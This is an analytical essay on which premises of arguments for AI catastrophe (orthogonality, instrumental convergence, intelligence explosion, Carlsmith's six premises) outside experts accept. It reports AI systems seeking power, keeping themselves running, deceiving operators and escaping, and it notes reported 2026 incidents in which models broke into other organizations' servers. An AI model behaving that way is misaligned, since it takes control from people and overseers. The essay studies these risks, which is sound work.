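# Which premises in arguments for AI catastrophic risk are accepted outside the AI safety community

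## The arguments, the people who make them and the people they address

An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm caused by artificial intelligence. Some authors count only events that kill a large share of humanity, while the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, count any globally devastating harm, as well as threats to human autonomy. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. It could happen without any deaths, for example if people lived on comfortably while machines made every important decision and this could never be reversed.

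Several different arguments lead to such outcomes. In the best-known one, AI systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend and take power from people in order to pursue them. People might also misuse AI, for instance to design a lethal pathogen or shut down a country's electricity. A system with no hostile aim might cause a catastrophe by accident, if it fails while running weapons or something else on which many lives depend. AI might concentrate power by letting a small group rule without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. Or people might hand decisions over to machines bit by bit, each time for a sensible reason, until they have little influence over what happens. News accounts usually reduce these arguments to two fears, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* does when it describes humans weaponizing AI and humans losing control of it.

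Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose developers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer the boat in circles, collecting points endlessly instead of winning the race. This harmed no one, and an argument that misalignment will lead to catastrophe needs further premises about what goals future systems will have, how capable they will become, and why nobody will stop them in time. An argument from misuse needs only a powerful tool and a malicious person. This is one reason the misalignment argument draws most of the philosophical attention and most of the suspicion.

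### From Good to the extinction statement

The misalignment argument is older than the AI safety community. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traced its parts back to Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant agents on the planet. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, added in 1959 that once a machine is good enough at designing machines, people can set it to design a better one, and so on. He thought the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

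The best-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good named the result an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nearly all later work on alignment is about this condition. Good also held that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1970 Good explained why an off switch might fail. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

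Muehlhauser compiled this history for LessWrong, a web forum, to help people judge how often others reach these conclusions independently. The record is mixed. Turing and Good had no movement behind them, but from 1991 a group of technological optimists called the extropians held hundreds of discussions on a mailing list, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, later developed ideas from it in public. So when two writers from the 2000s agree, they may well have learned from the same conversations.

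Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote at length about how a self-improving AI could go wrong. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that even harmless-looking goals could lead to trouble, because a system pursuing almost any goal does better if it protects itself, acquires resources and prevents others from changing its goals. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the ideas their standard academic form in a 2012 paper and then in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents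 with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Together, these claims suggest why a misaligned system might engage in power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in earnest only afterwards. In 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, joined Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in publicly warning that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all, as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Two years later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, restated part of the worry as ordinary engineering. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics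 Research*, it set out five research problems, including unwanted side effects and "reward hacking", which is what the boat was doing. A researcher could work on any of the five without having a view on superintelligence.

In 2023 two of the founders of modern machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, joined the people making these arguments. Hinton retired from Google so he could speak more freely, and told a conference at MIT that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us", according to AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. Bengio, who describes himself as more of an optimist, told Fortune (2023) that governments and the public should take both the short-term and the long-term dangers seriously. In Prothom Alo's *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, he makes a point similar to Omohundro's: "Once we have machines that have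 a self-preservation goal, we are in trouble."

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists signatories with no obvious stake in AI, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe.

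Signing that sentence commits a person to very little, because it specifies no route to extinction, date or probability. Someone who fears engineered pandemics could sign it alongside someone who fears a machine takeover. The Center kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern and to show them how many others shared that concern. The list is good evidence that worry about extinction had spread well beyond web forums by 2023, but readers can infer little from it about which premises the signatories share.

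### Inside and outside

The rationalist community grew up around a group of blogs, above all LessWrong, which Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members try to reason better by using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. Some people in both groups accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority now. The alignment community is broader and consists of the loosely connected researchers, forums, institutes and funders that work on risks from advanced AI. Many of them have roots in these movements, but many others do not.

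Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and found members of the community across technology companies, universities and policy organizations. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) is more critical, describing the community as insular and mostly a product of work outside academia. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also reports the complaint of ideological sameness, but adds that the field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

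For a long time, academics and alignment researchers kept their distance from each other. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Alignment researchers often skipped academic journals and conferences and published on LessWrong, where replies come in days. Their funding came largely from donors close to effective altruism. One of these, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the article's publication. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this account of the community's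 insularity comes from someone partly inside it.

The boundary of the AI safety community has become harder to draw. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Job titles are also little help in deciding who is an insider, or of which group. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at a US government center for AI standards, and in September 2026 joined OpenAI's board.

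Roytburg and Miller measured a slightly different divide, between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, meaning present harms such as bias. They mapped who wrote with whom across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. Yet among authors with at least two papers in the set, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. Keywords are a crude measure, and ethics researchers are only one kind of outsider; the study doesn't cover economists or philosophers. Still, the figures are more consistent with dense clusters and many people in between than with complete separation.

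Being inside or outside the AI safety community is a matter of degree. Russell wrote the mainstream AI textbook and also founded a center for alignment research at Berkeley. His agreement with a premise is stronger evidence of outside support than Yudkowsky's would be, but weaker than that of a labor economist who has never read LessWrong.

### September 2026

Until the second week of September 2026, the question of who accepts which premises interested mostly specialists. Two incidents disclosed in July had helped prepare for wider interest. OpenAI said that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing. According to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these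 cases.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, gave odds above 10%, and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would lose control irreversibly and very soon. Within days Amodei, by now Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for fellow senators.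 President Trump played down the need for government checks on AI development but granted that some regulation was necessary.

Views of a post measure attention, and many of the people who saw it were presumably appalled or amused rather than convinced. But the episode does show that people with no background in the subject were now hearing its conclusions, often without the reasoning, along with its jargon. "P(doom)", shorthand for a person's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, seems to have started on LessWrong, and people who use the term disagree on whether "doom" means extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, has called such numbers wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of machine learning, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

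One reply from that week is useful because it asks for the missing steps. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, set out a standard way of analyzing risk:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Under the assumptions of people who warn about AI, E is enormous because it covers all human life from sometime in the next decade until the sun burns out. But Benthall could not find a clear account of H. Benthall argued that "AI" names too many things to count as a hazard, and thought the more likely losses were much more mundane than extinction.

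The formula's terms also fall within different specialties. Machine-learning researchers know something about H, which covers what trained systems do and how they fail. V depends heavily on companies, markets and governments, which economists have views on. How to weigh future lives in E is a question for philosophers. The question is therefore which premises a specialist in one of these fields, with no ties to the alignment community, would already grant. Someone making an argument to these specialists can rely on the premises they already accept, but has to defend the others first. Few people agreed with Good in 1965, but a premise can be true without being widely accepted.

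Whether people accept the premise about misalignment depends largely on how strongly it is stated. Anyone who knows the boat-racing case will grant the weak form, that training sometimes produces behavior the developers did not want. The argument for catastrophe requires a strong form, in which the unwanted goals persist in systems capable of overpowering people and go unnoticed until it is too late. A machine-learning researcher can accept the weak form from daily experience and reject the strong one without contradiction.

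## How to tell whether a premise belongs to one community

The weak form of a premise is one that many people accept, and the strong form is the one that an argument's conclusion needs. For misalignment, a weak form is that AI systems sometimes pursue unintended goals, and a strong form is that a superintelligence will almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival. Asking whether outsiders accept "the misalignment premise" is therefore not very informative without specifying which form is meant.

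In this example, the strong form differs from the weak one in three ways: "sometimes" becomes "almost certainly", the systems are far more capable than existing ones, and the goals are deadly rather than just unintended. Someone could accept the first two changes but not the third if they think a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals might leave people alone.

How strong a premise has to be depends on the conclusion. The weak form is nearly enough to argue that governments should fund research on AI failures. Yudkowsky needs a much stronger premise because he argues, in Roytburg and Miller's summary, that nobody could control a superintelligence built with today's methods, and that it would wipe out humanity. Retreating to a weaker premise is fine if the conclusion becomes weaker too, but it is a mistake to defend the weak form and keep the strong conclusion. In the Into AI Safety podcast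 episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, the philosopher David Thorstad complains of a similar habit among defenders of runaway self-improvement, who he says retreat to weaker versions when challenged.

### Four tests

The most direct test is to ask specialists whether they accept a premise. If it belongs mainly to the alignment community, safety researchers should endorse it much more strongly than other people who work on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35 on the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. On "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", safety researchers averaged 1.29 and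 academics 2.93. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AIs can always be turned off than about whether they will develop these drives. The sample is weak, though, because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and they included roughly ten safety researchers at most, largely from a single fellowship program.

Specialists may also fail to endorse a premise because they don't recognize its name, so it helps to check whether the premise can be stated without the community's vocabulary. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but that cannot be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Yet 51% agreed with the statement about self-preservation and control, which expresses much of the same idea in plain words. The match is imperfect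 because a respondent might picture something like an animal's survival instinct, whereas instrumental convergence is about survival as a means to other goals. Unfamiliar vocabulary also doesn't show that an idea is fringe, since 43% of the same experts knew at most the name of empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning.

A slower test is whether anyone outside the community has defended the premise in a field's own journals. One example is the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon be orders of magnitude smarter than a typical person. Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), published in *Philosophical Studies*, that the hypothesis rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. He was responding to Bostrom and to David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, who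 had defended the hypothesis in 2010. This dispute took place within academic philosophy, but the boundary is blurry because Thorstad's article began as a working paper at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center with close ties to effective altruism. Publication only shows that a premise has had some scrutiny, and a lack of publications may just mean that nobody in the field found the question interesting.

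It also matters whether the conclusion fails without the premise. An argument that AI might kill everyone now alive gives people a reason to act whether or not longtermism is true, so an economist who rejects longtermism hasn't answered it. Denying that a dangerous system could go unnoticed until it was too late, however, would undermine most of the misalignment argument. Whether a premise is necessary depends on the argument, since arguments from misuse don't depend on misaligned goals.

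These tests help distinguish between a premise being unfamiliar, contested, community-specific and false. Many AI experts are unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and some may accept it once someone explains it. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and concluded that explaining the concepts should come first. But their lack of concern could instead explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find the worry implausible have little reason to read about it.

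A premise is community-specific if it is accepted mainly inside the alignment community and the relevant academic fields neither hold it widely nor defend it independently. A possible example is the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs might do, which Transformer lists among the unsubstantiated claims endorsed by LessWrong. The singularity hypothesis, by contrast, is contested, because specialists within a field are divided over it. The number of people who accept any of these premises doesn't settle whether it is false.

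### What a premise's origin can show

Calling a premise community-specific can lead people to commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim to be true or false by its origin. An example would be rejecting a claim about AI because somebody first posted it on a web forum. The philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses the argument that smoking bans must be a bad idea because Nazi Germany had them. The argument fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have discovered this even if the Nazi party had never existed.

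A claim's origin can still affect whether anyone has good reason to believe it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, uses the example of a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Someone who learns that a belief came from the toy may lose their reason for holding it, but they have not learned that it is false, since the toy is right about half the time. To conclude that the belief is probably false, they would need to know that it came from a source that is usually wrong, such as a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. Yudkowsky also thinks origins matter, and asks in *The Genetic Fallacy* what could determine how reliable a belief is, if not its causes.

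Klement also thinks it is fair to attack a belief's origin when an argument infers that the belief is true from the fact that people hold it. Suppose someone says that many eminent scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that the best explanation is that they have seen real evidence of danger. A critic can reply that many of them had read the same few authors. If this is the better explanation, the argument from the signatures fails, though the critic has given no reason to think that AI is safe. Boaz Miller argues more generally, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, that scientists may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different training, friends and funding sources.

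Some of the alignment community's premises may have had less independent scrutiny than their prominence suggests. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one common answer, according to Transformer, was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, authors must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In *Democratising Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers who had criticized the study of existential risk complained that they faced a much higher burden of proof than people with orthodox views. Their example was the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which they said the community had adopted with almost no peer-reviewed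 research behind it. These researchers were not neutral, since they were describing the reception of their own work.

Academic review has its own problems. Transformer also reports that overworked computer science reviewers increasingly pass papers to ChatGPT, and that discussions on LessWrong can be more detailed than anything in traditional venues. So a premise's origin is a reason to look for independent criticism of it, and sometimes there is plenty, as with the singularity hypothesis.

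### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Researchers can break down arguments that people have already made in public, instead of asking experts to rate premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) does this with the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews typically last two to three hours and often turn to AI. The three researchers, who work at business schools, covered episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026), except for two they could not obtain.

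Language models did the reading. They summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and the premises behind them. At each stage two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. The models sorted the premises into five types:

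- factual, about how things are or have been
- forecast, about what will happen
- causal, about what leads to what
- definitional, about what a term covers
- evaluative, about what is good or bad

They also filled in premises that a guest seemed to take for granted. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one of these.

On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person, and judged that one speaker could not hold both in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then searched for the premises that clashed, and counted a clash as a root disagreement if settling the other clashes would not resolve it.

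Arguments about AI contain many factual premises, so some disagreements would be about facts even if people disagreed at random. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues calculated a base rate for each type of premise:

base rate = average over all pairs of (premises of that type in both arguments ÷ all premises in both arguments)

If disagreement were spread evenly over the premises, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its base rate. On existential risk, the shares were quite different:

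| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Base rate | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

Causal premises and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, while disagreements about facts were half as common as expected. Twelve speakers gave the most common pessimistic story, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Ten optimists replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved.

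When Koçak and colleagues counted all disagreements, not only the root ones, 16.1% were about values, almost exactly the base rate. People did clash over values, but those clashes more often depended on another disagreement. The method can detect disputes about values when they are central. In the debate on AI companionship, 29.6% of root disagreements were about values, although that debate was too small to show that values mattered more than its base rate predicted.

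### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence permanently. They appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can keep those risks manageable. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and to add guardrails as they build smarter ones. He also expects many groups to be building AI at once, so people can use the good systems against any that go rogue. He pointed out that engineers made jet engines safe by refining them over decades, without starting from a general theory of safety.

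Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more while modifying itself. The system could also store parts of its code where no one could check them. People can recover from an ordinary cybersecurity failure and try again, but they could not do so after an existential catastrophe.

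The models found seven disagreements between them and classed three as roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can good AI systems stop rogue ones, so that society recovers from failures? (causal)
- Does the historical pattern, in which countermeasures follow each new technology, apply to risks that allow no second chance? (factual)

The other four, including whether guardrails can be reliable and whether better systems are also safer, all depend on the forecast about gradual progress. The two arguments also show how the base rate works. Of their 23 premises, 12 (52%) are factual, but only one of the three root disagreements is factual.

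In both the causal and the factual disagreement, Yampolskiy's premise is that existential risks allow no second chance. This is close to being true by definition, and LeCun could accept it, but he predicts that someone would contain a failure before it became existential. LeCun could also accept Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, since people fly in jets without any such guarantee. To show that catastrophe is likely, Yampolskiy needs the stronger premise that, without a guarantee, a fatal failure will probably happen eventually.

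Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not disagree about values, because both treat extinction as unacceptable. That is very likely right, but none of the 23 premises is a value judgment, so the evidence is mostly that neither man said otherwise. The conclusion gets some support from an adversarial collaboration in which forecasters with opposing views on AI risk spent months examining each other's reasons and also found little moral disagreement.

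Some disagreements don't fit the five types. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims about existential risk make no testable predictions, while Yudkowsky described how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models labeled this a factual disagreement, but it is at least partly about what should count as evidence, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for such disputes.

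The human checks covered only the first part of the process. Two doctoral students extracted arguments themselves from thirty of the summaries, then reviewed the models' extractions. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. But the models had written those summaries, and the study reports no similar check of the disagreements, on which the percentages depend. For existential risk, the two models that worked separately found the same conflict 74% of the time and located it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time.

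All of this material comes from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and the questions, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues classified speakers as optimists or pessimists. The two groups disagree most often about causal claims and forecasts, but the study did not record who belonged to the alignment community, so it cannot show which of these claims outsiders accept.

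## The misalignment argument written out premise by premise

Podcast guests leave many of their premises unspoken, so the premises of the misalignment argument are easier to see in works that set it out at length. The three most important here are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014); Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder now called Coefficient Giving; and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All three arguments end with humanity losing control to machines, but they rely on different premises, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

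### Bostrom's version

In outline, Bostrom's argument is:

1. An intelligence explosion will produce a system that far surpasses every human.
2. That system will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no person, government or rival system can stop it.
3. Its intelligence will not guarantee that it has humane goals (orthogonality).
4. For almost any goals it might have, acquiring resources and preventing interference will help it achieve them (instrumental convergence).
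5. Its developers will not have managed to give it goals that are safe to pursue with that much power.

If all five are true, the system will probably take control from humanity for good.

The premise about developers is necessary because orthogonality implies only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, not that one will. Carlsmith notes that high intelligence might tend to go with certain goals in practice, a point he first heard from Chalmers. Bales and colleagues discuss a similar objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain the goals of real systems, so a claim about most possible goals may be true but irrelevant. Bales and colleagues think the argument would be stronger if its defenders said more about which goals future systems are likely to have.

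The intelligence explosion rests on an argument of its own. Bostrom thinks the speed of progress depends on how much good-quality effort goes into improving AI and on how hard AI is to improve. After a point he calls "crossover", AI systems supply most of the effort themselves, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Chalmers argues in three steps, from human-level AI to AI that surpasses most humans, and from there to AI far beyond them. According to Bales and colleagues, both philosophers assume something like a proportionality thesis:

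C(t) = a × I(t)

Here I(t) is the amount of intelligence available at time t, C(t) is the capacity to design intelligent systems, and a is a positive constant. The equation makes sense only if one system can be, say, 1.3 times as intelligent as another. If people can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, nobody can state the thesis. Bales and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation. They point out that the thesis has to hold only until AI is very capable, and that the gains could take years of trial and error. They think neither side has made a fully convincing case.

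### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people, since a system that could not see this would have no reason to seek power. The premises are that, by 2070:

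1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
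5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

The premise about difficulty is a comparison, so someone can reject it and still think alignment is hard. Passing off unsafe systems as safe might be just as hard as building safe ones, for instance because ordinary testing exposes the unsafe systems.

Carlsmith's six premises deliberately don't assume an intelligence explosion, sudden progress, or one group getting far ahead, though he found that people often think the argument needs one of these. The argument also doesn't require a single system to take over. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans even though no one human or institution rules the world. Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis therefore weakens Bostrom's version of the argument much more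 than Carlsmith's. It still weakens Carlsmith's somewhat, because slower progress gives people more time to notice failures and fix them.

Because Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion, he also has to explain why companies and governments would fail to contain a series of smaller disasters, possibly over many years, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question. Bostrom hardly needs to explain why nobody stops an AI system once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

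### How academic philosophers rebuild the argument

Bales and colleagues organize the argument around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them. Superintelligence is only one of the reasons they give for thinking that AI might get power. Software is easy to copy, so many capable systems could take power if they cooperated, even if none were superintelligent. People might also hand power over because the systems are useful. For example, a military might let AI control its drones.

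A few common objections don't apply to this reconstruction. It doesn't require AI to be conscious or to have humanlike desires. It also doesn't assume that intelligence is a single quantity, because being very good at tasks that bring power is enough. It does assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind, which Bales and colleagues consider an open question. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is very likely.

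The philosopher Leonard Dung makes the argument deductively valid, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
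5. If such AI tries, it will succeed.

Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, but encourages readers to attach probabilities to the premises. The last premise is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed on trying. This definition makes the first premise stronger than the simple forecast about technology it resembles. LeCun, for example, would have to reject it because he expects good AI systems to stop rogue ones. The misalignment premise is easier to satisfy than it first appears. If many companies and states can build such AI, a single failure to align it is enough to make the premise true.

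### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes an argument with roughly these premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and do not understand how those numbers produce behavior.
2. Training a system to behave well will almost certainly not give it inner drives that remain compatible with human well-being once it has more power than it had in training.
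3. A superhuman system will pursue whatever goals it ends up with persistently, and will use the world's resources to do so.
4. If it comes into conflict with humanity, it will win.

So if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, everyone dies.

Because of the "if," Yudkowsky and Soares can drop two of Carlsmith's premises. They don't need to say when superhuman AI will arrive, or that anyone will have strong incentives to build it. Someone who expects governments to ban superhuman AI can accept the whole argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope for something like a ban.

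It is less clear whether they also drop the intelligence explosion. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique from the University of Tunis, treats the book as a restatement of the chain from Good to Bostrom (intelligence explosion, superintelligence, lethal misalignment), now presented as a certainty. But in a fictional story in the book, according to AI Frontiers, an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" defeats humanity. It can copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without breaks. The story suggests that the argument can work without an intelligence explosion, though one would make the AI's victory easier.

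Their conclusion is stronger than Carlsmith's in one respect, because it requires that people die, not only that they lose power. Soares explained the extra step on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people and are using the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Yudkowsky and Soares also present their conclusion as nearly certain, which requires every premise to be nearly certain too. For a conclusion that depends on four premises to be 95% likely, the premises must have an average probability of almost 99%. They reply that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the details. For example, people know that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison supports the premise about conflict but gives no reason to think training will produce a system that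 humanity has to fight.

Two reviewers found gaps of this sort. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) lists the questions as how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. None of the four premises covers the last question. Developers might learn from earlier, weaker systems how to align later ones, or those systems' failures might frighten governments into acting.

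### Working through Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the premises before it are true. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares later did the same with numbers he chose "off the cuff".

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running total | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
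| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 90% |
| 4. Some seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% | 95% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |
| All six | | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith's total is therefore:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

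Suppose someone accepts all of these numbers except the one for premise 3, that aligned systems are much harder to build. If they think this is only 10% likely, the total falls to about 1.3%. At 80%, it rises to about 10%. Even someone certain of it would reach only about 13%, because four of the other five premises would still have a substantial chance of being false. Anyone that pessimistic about alignment would probably raise the estimates for premises 4 and 5 too.

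The figure for premise 1 is a forecast from 2021. A reader who thinks developers can already build such systems, or soon will, would set it close to 100%, which raises the overall probability to about 8%.

Soares's total is more than thirteen times Carlsmith's. They differ most on premises 3 and 5, where Soares's figures are more than twice as high. These two premises account for well over half of the gap on a log scale. They disagree much less about whether anyone will be able to build such systems.

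Carlsmith asked readers not to rely heavily on these estimates. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which premises he had come to find more convincing.

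### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

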